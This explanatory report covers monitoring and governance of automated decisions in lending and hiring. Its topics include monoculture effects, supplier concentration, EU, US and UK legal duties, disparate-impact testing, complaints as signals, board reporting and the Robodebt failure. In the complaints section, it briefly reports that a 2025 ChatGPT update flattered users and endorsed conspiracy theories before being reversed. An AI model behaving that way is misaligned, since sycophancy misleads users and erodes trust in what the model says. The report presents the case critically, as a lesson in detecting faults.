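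When employers share a supplier of hiring models, applicants can face repeated rejection. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and models used the results to recommend whom to consider. On average, the models rejected 42% of applications. If rejections were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected for all four, but 10% were. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, which is also more than chance would produce.

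Other researchers had earlier sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and the number of people rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in countries, jobs and methods, so the supplier may not explain the whole difference. The excess also doesn't prove that the rejections were mistaken, since some applicants may have suited none of the jobs they chose. But when Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the supplier's models, each was rated acceptable by at least 52.

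*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten language models before and after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Each model chose between pairs of invented job candidates. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after post-training. Most of the increase seems to have come from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would want. But the rate after post-training was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. A company that tested only its own model could not measure these rates, because they depend on how other models judge the same candidates.

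*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply to such worries, argues that a shared algorithm may change who ends up unemployed but need not leave more people without jobs. Once one employer has hired its favourite candidate, other employers have to choose from those who remain, so being rejected by one doesn't mean being rejected by all. The simulated job market of Kim, Garg and colleagues gives this some support. In a simple test, more applicants failed to get any interview when all employers used the same model. But when each employer had one job to fill, sharing a model meant that the people who were hired got jobs they liked better.

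That argument is weaker for loans, because the number of loans isn't fixed like the number of vacancies. The lender approves everyone who scores below 6%. If five lenders use the same broken feed and refuse the same customer, none of them has to lend to somebody else instead.

### What financial authorities can see

No single lender can measure how many of its competitors use the same feed or model. Financial authorities are better placed, but they are still at an early stage. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, published advice on tracking AI in finance that suggested indicators for authorities and examined firms' reliance on a few critical suppliers. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board found dependence on suppliers and correlated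 market behaviour "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because authorities lacked data.

At a meeting in June 2026, members of the Financial Stability Board discussed sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026). They were also particularly concerned that several shocks together could trigger many weaknesses at once across the whole financial system, not only those related to AI.

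The board's 2025 advice considers how critical a supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily firms could replace the supplier. The lender can ask similar questions about its credit bureau: how many decisions would stop or go wrong if the bureau failed, how many other lenders depend on it, and how long switching would take. If a failure would affect 50,000 decisions a day, most other lenders depend on the same bureau and switching would take six months, the lender needs a tested fallback more than another monitoring chart.

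### Harm that has no price

The $200 used to set the lender's deadline leaves out the applicant's losses. Someone who borrows $10,000 elsewhere for three years at 18% interest instead of 10% pays about $1,400 more. If half of the 1,500 people wrongly refused each day do that, each day's refusals cost them about $1 million in total, over three times what the lender loses. Including their losses would cut the lender's deadline from 80 hours to about 18.

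Some harm is hard to express in dollars, such as when a family loses the house they were about to buy or an innocent person spends months under suspicion of fraud. Putting a price on such harm can make it look like an ordinary business cost. Limits set in dollars can also protect the organisation that sets them while undercounting harm to everyone else. For example, a limit on financial losses would not have stopped Michigan's fraud software, because its errors didn't show up as losses in the agency's accounts.

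Money limits are still useful because they let the lender compare very different systems, and they produce a deadline that managers find hard to ignore. A limit on the number of people harmed also involves awkward judgements, since somebody has to decide how many wrong refusals are too many.

But the objection is right about limits based only on the organisation's own losses. The lender should also limit the number of people wrongly refused, and act on whichever limit it reaches first. With the business owner's tolerance of 500 extra wrong refusals, the lender reaches the eight-hour deadline for the broken feed after losing only about $100,000. For the most serious errors, such as reporting an innocent person for fraud, one confirmed case should trigger an investigation.

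The lender should also check its assumptions about what happens to the people it refuses. It could contact 200 of them a month later and ask whether they found a loan elsewhere and what it cost. If 60 had been refused everywhere they applied, an estimate that assumed refused applicants could borrow from a competitor would be far too low.

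## How compliance officers show that decisions are lawful

A risk manager at the hypothetical lender can decide that a $1 million loss is tolerable, but a compliance officer has less freedom because the lender owes some legal duties to every applicant, whatever they cost to meet. A regulator or court may also ask the lender, years later, to prove that it met those duties in a particular case.

### From a duty to a piece of evidence

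For each duty, the lender needs a control, meaning a step it takes to comply, and each control must leave evidence that it worked. Application 48213 illustrates how the lender can meet or miss these requirements. The lender refused this $10,000 loan on March 3 because it misread a monthly salary of $3,000 as annual income. Suppose this happened in 2027 and the applicant lives in Colorado, where a new law on automated decisions takes effect on January 1 of that year.

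| Duty | Control | Evidence | Measure to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that software helps to decide | A link beside the application form | A dated copy of the page the applicant saw | Share of applications made with the link on screen |
| Give the true reasons for a refusal | Software fills in the letter from the decision record | The letter, the record and the method that chose the reason | Share of sampled letters with a doubtful reason |
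| Offer a human review | A trained reviewer reads the documents | The payslip, the reviewer's reasons and the time taken | Age of the oldest open request |
| Correct wrong data | Staff change the figure and rescore | Old value, new value and source | Corrections per data source |

The first failure is the notice to applicants. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) allows a prominent public notice, such as a link near where people apply. The lender's website has one, but this applicant used the comparison site's form and never saw it. A test of the lender's own website would show full compliance even though 7,500 people a day were applying without notice.

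The refusal letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason. This matches the record, which shows that the model received an income of $3,000, so software that compares letters with records would not detect that the figure is wrong. The applicant can spot the mistake only if the letter also gives the figure and its source. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal or tell applicants how to obtain them. Stating that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

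Staff can check whether a letter gives the real reason for a decision by changing the input it cites and running the application again. Raising this applicant's income to $36,000 lowers the score from 31% to 3%, so income did decide the case. If another letter cites a short credit history, but a longer history leaves the score unchanged, that letter is probably misleading. If 12 of 200 sampled letters fail this test, about 1,200 of the day's 20,000 letters may give a doubtful reason. Some of those reasons will be accurate, because changing two inputs together can move the score even when changing either one alone does not.

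The applicant sends a payslip and asks for a review. Colorado requires the lender to offer one "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. Reviewer R17 approves the loan at 16:20 and writes "Payslip shows $3,000 a month". This is decent evidence of a real review, while a note that read only "reviewed, no change" would prove very little. The lender should also decide in advance when a review would be commercially unreasonable, because a reason invented after a complaint will look like an excuse.

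Colorado's right to correction covers the $3,000 income but not the 31% score, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores. In practice, correcting the income also produces a new score. The lender has to make this correction for only one person, but searching for other incomes under $5,000 from the same site would find the rest of the errors. If staff correct 40 incomes from one source in a week and two from all other sources combined, an engineer should look at that source.

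Lenders can use their federal refusal notice in Colorado, instead of sending a second letter, if it also contains what the state requires. Adding a few sentences about the software's role and the applicant's rights may be enough.

### Which duties apply, and when

Several of these laws changed in 2026. This is how they stood in December:

| Law | Duties that affect monitoring | Status in December 2026 |
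|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logs, human oversight, monitoring, incident reports | For credit scoring, from December 2, 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 |
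| US ECOA and Regulation B | Specific reasons; no discrimination | In force, but narrower since July 21, 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Notice, explanation, correction, human review, records | From January 1, 2027 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Notice, opt-out or human appeal, explanation | From January 1, 2027 |

The EU AI Act treats checks on people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendment delayed the duties for credit assessment from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. Duties for high-risk AI covered by EU product laws start on August 2, 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

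The act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

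Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the general monitoring duty by following the EU's existing rules on their internal governance. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.

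Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in the most severe cases. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights can count, so unlawful discrimination by a loan model may be a serious incident even if nobody is injured. The lender therefore needs to record who learned of a fault and when. If reviewers flag a suspicious pattern on a Monday and their manager opens the message on Wednesday of the next week, nine of the 15 days may already have passed.

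Article 22 of the **GDPR**, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

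Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice shape what this means for lenders. The 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people for banks. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it, even if the bank decides whether to lend. A lender that buys a fraud or credit score should therefore measure how often its staff depart from that score. If they rarely do, having a person make the final decision may make little legal difference.

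In the 2025 case, an Austrian woman couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result could be. The lender can produce that explanation with the same rerun it uses to test its letters. A company that considers the details a trade secret must give them to the authority or court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to know.

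The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

**The UK** has relaxed its version of Article 22. Companies may now make significant decisions automatically on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to give people a way to complain about how their personal data is used, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

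On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed a law replacing the state's 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect. The new law dropped the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), though the state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply. Lenders have 30 days after a refusal to describe in plain language what the software did, and must keep records for at least three years. Applicants can also ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the sources of their data. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement.

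The act excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so the 400 people a day that the lender's fraud screen rejects may have no right to a human review in Colorado. Federal law still entitles them to the reasons for their rejection.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1, the day the act takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objects that this doesn't bind future enforcement. The complaint is fair for whatever the final rules add, but weaker for notices and records, because the act has set out those duties since May and lenders already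 send refusal letters.

A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the start date as January 1.

**California**'s rules start on the same day, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, whereas Colorado's also cover software that assists a decision and affects the outcome. Under the agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses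 must let people either opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a reviewer who can overturn them.

These rules may barely affect the lender's loan decisions. California exempts personal financial information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already regulates, according to Capco's *California's new automated decisionmaking technology rules*. The rules could still cover software that the lender uses to screen its own job applicants. A compliance officer can't assume that California's exemption also applies in Colorado, because Colorado's act names lending among the services it covers.

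### The dispute over unintended discrimination

Discrimination can be intentional, as when a lender refuses people because of their race. A practice that looks neutral can also discriminate if it "adversely affect[s] people based on protected class status" (National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*), which US lawyers call disparate impact. A rule against lending to anyone who has moved house in the past year might have a disparate impact if one ethnic group moves more often.

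The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, changed Regulation B in April 2026. The new version took effect on July 21 and expressly states that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact and now seeks direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center lists three major changes, and the duty to give reasons is not among them.

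Defenders of the change point out that ECOA forbids discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, but doesn't mention effects. They also worry that lenders will adjust their models to equalise results between groups, and so treat people differently because of race. Critics reply that a neutral-looking rule can exclude a group as thoroughly as one intended to do so, and that proof of intent is rare when a model makes the decision, because a model has no motive.

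The lender would be unwise to stop testing. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so someone refused a loan in December 2026 could still sue in late 2031, well after the next presidential election. The five-year limit is also a good reason to keep refused applicants' records for that long, even though Regulation B requires only 25 months in most consumer cases.

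### Testing for unequal outcomes

A common first test is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. It compares each group's success rate with that of the most successful group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning. Many lenders also use the rule, although no federal credit rule makes it a safe harbour.

The rule ignores the number of applicants, so it needs a companion that asks whether chance could explain the gap:

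*z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the approval rate for both groups together. When there is no real difference, z falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. The two tests can disagree in both directions:

| | Large groups | Small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in each group | 2,000 | 20 |
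| Approval rates | 62% and 50% | 60% and 45% |
| Ratio | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Four-fifths rule | Passes | Fails |
| z | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| Plausible range for the true ratio | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.41 to 1.37 |

In the large groups, z is 0.12 ÷ √(0.56 × 0.44 × 0.001), or about 7.6, so chance is an implausible explanation. If the rates had been equal, 240 more people in the second group would have received loans, yet the rule does not flag the gap. In the small groups, three people account for the whole difference, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about four comparisons out of ten.

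Under the 1978 guidelines, smaller differences can still matter, and larger ones may rest on too few people to be reliable. A compliance officer should therefore report the size of the gap and its plausible range instead of a pass or fail. Ratios also need care when approval or refusal rates are very low. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio of approval rates is a comfortable 0.94, but the second group is refused four times as often.

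When chance can't explain a gap, the next step is to look for its cause, because the gap alone doesn't prove discrimination. Suppose 7% of the first group and 25% of the second applied through the comparison site, and the lender refused them all because of the misread salaries. If the lender approved two-thirds of everyone else in each group, the overall approval rates are 0.93 × 2/3 = 62% and 0.75 × 2/3 = 50%. The legal test would then have uncovered an engineering fault in the data feed that explains the entire gap, and repairing the feed would remove the difference.

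Some gaps remain after every fault is fixed. Courts that accept disparate-impact claims usually ask whether the practice serves a real business need, and whether another practice would serve it with a smaller effect on the group. Suppose the model uses the number of months at an applicant's current address. Removing that input narrows the gap from 12 points to seven, raises the average default rate from 3% to 3.01%, and lowers the expected profit on a loan from $300 to $299. The lender would struggle to defend keeping the input for an extra dollar of profit per loan. However, it should get legal advice before removing the input, because choosing a model for its effect on a racial group may itself invite a claim of intentional discrimination.

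### When nobody recorded the group

The lender knows applicants' ages but usually doesn't know their race. Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking about race, with exceptions that include most home loans, where they have to ask. When race isn't recorded, an analyst can estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the best-known method, which the CFPB used in its own fair-lending work.

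Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 30% belong to group B. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood where one in every 100,000 members of group A and four in every 100,000 members of group B live. The weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for A and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for B, so the chance that the applicant belongs to group B is 1.2 ÷ (0.7 + 1.2), or 63%. The analyst then counts the applicant as 0.63 of a person in group B and 0.37 in group A.

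Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group can hide most of a real gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 62% of group A and 50% of group B. If 1,000 applicants each have an 80% chance of belonging to group B and another 1,000 each have a 20% chance, the lender will approve 52.4% of the first set and 59.6% of the second. The weighted approval rates are then 58.2% for group A and 53.8% for group B, so a true gap of 12 percentage points appears to be only 4.3.

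The analyst can recover the true figure by comparing the two sets. Approvals fall by 7.2 points as the share of group B rises by 60 points, which implies a 12-point fall as the share rises from zero to 100%. This works only if the neighbourhood doesn't itself affect approvals. If the model also marks down certain postcodes, that effect will be wrongly counted as an effect of race.

Estimates of this kind are useful for large groups but not for individuals, so the lender shouldn't use them to decide anyone's loan. Staff can also rerun old applications with only the name or postcode changed. If the score differs, the model is directly using information that may stand in for race.

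Sensitive data is also hard to obtain in Europe, where the GDPR restricts its use. The AI Act permits some use of it to find and correct bias, and the Digital Omnibus extended that legal basis, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The conditions are strict, so a compliance officer would still need to show that less sensitive data would not be enough.

### Complaints and appeals as a signal

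Applicants know things that the lender's systems don't record. One may recognise that a debt in the credit file belongs to a relative with the same name, and another may know that the lender's letter never arrived. If the online form rejects a character in someone's surname, that person can't submit an application. There is then no decision record to sample, so only a complaint will reveal the fault.

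Counting only total complaints discards much of this information, so the extra complaints caused by the broken credit bureau feed would get lost among the usual 200 a day. Customers of the affected bank normally send only about ten of those complaints. During the fault they send 25, a jump that chance would almost never produce. The lender could detect the fault on the first day if it linked each complaint to the decision record and counted complaints by bank, source and stated reason.

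*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal version of this. Affected people report problems with a specific system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The proposal is modeled on the US reporting system for vaccine side effects, where an unusually frequent complaint leads to further investigation. In the paper's lending example, a nonprofit collects reports from a bank's applicants and looks for a group that suffers more than its share of harm. An outside collector could also notice that five lenders have refused the same people because of one bad data feed. The proposal comes from a position paper, and Dai and colleagues know of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

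Dai and colleagues' main example of relying on complaints is OpenAI's April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model flattered them and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had not caught the problem beforehand, but so many people posted about it that the company reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected nearly everyone and made entertaining posts. Complaints are less likely to expose a fault that leads one small bank to refuse loans to a few hundred customers, because few people are affected and their posts would be less entertaining.

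People also differ in how readily they complain. Suppose one fault wrongly refuses 300 homeowners, of whom 3% complain, and another wrongly refuses 2,000 recent immigrants, of whom 0.2% complain. The lender receives nine complaints about the smaller fault and four about the larger one. If it repairs faults in order of complaints, it will repair the smaller one first. Applicants who don't know that software made the decision, can't read the decision letter or expect nothing from an appeal are the least likely to complain. People whom the lender approved by mistake have no reason to complain.

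So the lender has to ask some of the refused applicants who did not complain. When it calls 200 refused applicants about finding credit elsewhere, it could also ask whether the figures in their letters were right. Suppose six of 200 people who had not complained can prove that their figures were wrong. That is 3%, which implies about 600 such people among the day's 19,800 refused applicants who did not complain, though the true number could be between about 200 and 1,300. The rate may also be different among people who don't answer the phone.

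Appeals need the same treatment as complaints, but when a reviewer upholds an appeal, somebody should also record the cause and search for other decisions with the same defect. Otherwise the lender corrects errors only for people who had the time and confidence to appeal.

### What happened to New York City's disclosure law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, offers some evidence on whether organisations comply with disclosure duties. It covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate for any group. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but the law sets no minimum.

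In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these disclosures as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Employers judge for themselves whether their software matters enough to fall under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing broke the law or doesn't use software the law covers.

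New York State's Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's department had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The difference suggests that the city's low count was partly due to how the city checked for violations.

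The department had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, and job applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, according to the Comptroller's press release on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who didn't know about the software couldn't complain about it. The department also handled complaints inconsistently and did little proactive enforcement. It has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

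Colorado could face the same difficulty, because only the attorney general can enforce its new duties and the legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, enough for less than half of one full-time post. A lender that has heard nothing from a regulator therefore can't assume its notices work. Its compliance staff could apply for a loan every month through each route, including the comparison site, and record whether they saw the notice, what reason they received and how long a human review took.

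## What executives and boards need to see

The hypothetical lender's charts, samples, loss estimates and legal tests would fill hundreds of pages a month. Its board meets for a few hours a month and has other business, so it may read only one page about automated decisions. The right contents for that page depend on which choices only executives and the board can make.

### Choices only they can make

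To decide whether to automate a decision, executives need to know how often people and software each make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose loan officers and the lender's system each decide the same 2,000 old applications, and careful reviewers find that the officers got 3% wrong and the system 2%. That favours the system, but executives also need to know its worst plausible failure, because a single fault can affect 1,500 people in a day. Some decisions, such as Michigan's findings of intentional fraud, are unsuitable for automation.

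Staff can propose limits on harm, such as $1 million and 500 wrongly refused people per fault, but only the board can accept that much harm on the lender's behalf. The board therefore needs to know how many people a fault harmed and what happened to them, as well as what the lender lost.

Executives also decide how much to spend on control. Suppose a manager proposes halving the reviewers' daily sample of 400 files, which would save about $270,000 a year. The lender would then take longer to find a broken data feed, and would make about 1,000 more wrong refusals each time a feed broke. At $200 per wrong refusal, the cut saves money unless feeds break more than about four times in three years. But if the lender counts the extra interest that refused applicants pay elsewhere, each wrong refusal costs about $900, and the cut makes sense only if feeds break less than once every three years. Executives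 therefore need to see how often feeds break and what each wrong refusal costs, as well as the $270,000 saving.

Finally, somebody has to decide when to withdraw a system, based on how often it has crossed its limits and how the lender would manage without it. The lender's 30,000 daily loans earn about $9 million. Its loan officers can decide only 4,000 applications a day by hand, so without the system it would forgo about $8 million a day, although some applicants would wait. The broken credit bureau feed costs far less, and it affects 2,500 applicants a day, few enough for the loan officers to handle. Executives should therefore insist on a way to withdraw part of a system.

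### A poor report and a better one

The OCC's November 2026 framework for bank examiners, which Morrison Foerster summarises, lists what internal reports may cover, and the list suits the lender well. It includes the most important uses of AI, the people accountable for them and any significant changes. It also includes control exceptions (cases where a safeguard failed or somebody bypassed it), incidents, and what the bank did for affected customers. The last two items are concentrations, such as heavy reliance on one supplier, and assurance results, meaning what tests and audits found.

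Suppose the credit bureau's feed breaks on June 9 and stays broken for six days. The board might receive this:

| Measure | June | Target | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions made | 1.5 million | 1.4 million | Green |
| Average accuracy | 97.4% | 97% | Green |
| Overall | | | Green |

Every figure is correct. The error rate was 2% on 24 days and 5% on the other six, which averages 2.6%. But while the fault lasted, the lender wrongly refused six in ten applicants who were customers of the affected bank.

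A better page for the same month would use the OCC's list and start with what the board has to decide:

| Item | June |
|---|---|
| Decisions for the board | Pay $400,000 a year for staff to answer alarms on nights, weekends and holidays? Pay $2 million a year for a second credit bureau? |
| Material uses and owners | Loan decisions, 50,000 a day: J. Moss, head of lending. Refund agent, 400 a day: P. Hale, head of loan servicing |
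| Incident | June 9–14: blank credit histories led to about 9,000 wrong refusals (limit 500). Cost to the lender: about $3 million (limit $1 million). Cost to applicants: perhaps $6 million |
| Customer remediation | Letters went to all 9,000 by June 22. So far 3,100 have taken a loan and 2,200 had already borrowed elsewhere |
| Control exceptions | An alarm went off on the night of June 9. It went to an analyst on leave, and nobody read it until June 14 |
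| Significant changes | Since June 18 the refund agent can read borrowers' emails. Risk managers have not finished ranking it again |
| Concentrations | Loan decisions, credit limits and collections all depend on one credit bureau. Switching would take six months |
| Assurance results | Internal audit checked 20 earlier alarms. Staff had acted on 14 of them in time |
| Not known | What happened to the 3,700 people who have not replied. Whether the plan for a bureau outage works |

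The $3 million, about $500,000 a day, consists of $1.8 million from wrong refusals and $1.2 million from credit limits and collections. If somebody had read the alarm at once and stopped the fault by the end of June 10, the lender would have saved about $2 million. Paying $400,000 a year for cover is worthwhile if it prevents one such delay every five years.

The second bureau is harder to judge. With prompt alarms, a similar fault would cost about $1 million, so paying $2 million a year for a second bureau looks expensive. But if the first bureau went offline and loan officers had to decide everything by hand, the lender would forgo about $8 million a day. The second bureau would pay for itself if it prevented one such day every four years. A director should ask how likely such an outage is, because the page doesn't include that estimate.

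A monthly report comes too late for an emergency. The June fault passed the 500-person limit after eight hours, and executives should hear about a breach like that the same day.

### How information gets lost on the way up

Averaging hid the June fault from readers of the poor report, and colour ratings can hide even more. If nine of the lender's ten systems are green and the tenth is wrongly refusing thousands of people, a manager may well rate all ten systems together as green. The lender should report each Tier 1 system separately and show the figure for the worst-affected group beside the average.

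Wording also gets softer at each level. An analyst writes, "We are wrongly refusing 1,500 people a day." Her manager reports a data problem affecting some approvals. The head of department, who has six other items to cover, mentions a minor data-quality issue that the team is managing. Nobody has lied, but the final version leaves out the number, the people and the urgency. A simple remedy is to attach the analyst's original message to anything that goes to executives.

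Measures get less informative when people's pay depends on them. Suppose executives reward teams for closing alerts within a day. The average closing time falls from three days to ten hours, partly because staff now close alerts without finding the cause. The lender could also report the share of alerts that come back within a month. If that share rises from 5% to 30%, the faster closing times are no improvement.

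People also hold back bad news, sometimes for innocent reasons. A manager who expects to repair a fault by Friday may see no point in reporting it on Tuesday. If a warning has to go through four people who each pass it on 80% of the time, it reaches the board only 41% of the time. Adding a separate route that works half the time, such as an auditor who reports directly to the board, raises this to about 70%, provided the two routes don't fail for the same reason.

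Directors may be adding another layer of summary by using AI to condense their board papers. According to PwC, 40% of directors use AI in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier, and PwC lists summarising board papers among the possible uses. An AI summary of a 200-page board pack could omit the one sentence about an alarm that nobody read. Directors should read the page on automated decisions themselves.

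### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a warning can reach the top of an organisation and then be missing from the document that matters. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. The commission's overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Amounts here are in Australian dollars.

The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, compared the income people had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. Benefits depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but employers often reported a single figure for the whole year. If the person didn't explain a difference, software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income.

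Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job, claims benefits for 13 fortnights with no income, and declares everything correctly. The software spreads the $26,000 over 26 fortnights, recording $1,000 of income in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the software calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total. A 10% penalty brings the debt to $6,435, although the student owes nothing.

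Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of these discrepancies a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people reply online. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

The government expected the package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report calling for a royal commission, puts the number of people with debts at about 433,000, which is higher because some never paid anything. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's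 *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share it.

Warnings began before the scheme did. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received the earliest legal advice:

| When | Warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advise that averaging may not fit the law | Ministers read in February 2015 that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March omits averaging and states that no new law is needed |
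| 2015 | In trials, only about 40% of people make contact | Human Services launches the scheme without properly evaluating the trials |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports and a letter from the main welfare charities' body describe wrong debts | Ministers defend the scheme |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asks about the law | Officials supply new advice that supports averaging, then the 2014 advice with an untrue explanation. The Ombudsman's report does not question the scheme's legality |
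| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members rule that averaging alone can't prove a debt | Human Services corrects those cases and carries on with the rest |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice rejects averaging | Nobody finalises it or acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for the debt in a court case | Human Services tries to end the case by recalculating that person's debt as zero, but also seeks the Solicitor-General's advice |
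| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income alone can't establish a debt | The government stops the practice in November |

An assistant director also expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing, and other staff told the commission that they had felt silenced, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). In 2017 the consulting firm PwC drafted a critical report for Human Services. The New Daily (2023) reported that PwC never delivered it because the department indicated that a presentation would be enough. The royal commissioner said a PwC partner's evidence about this "challenges credulity".

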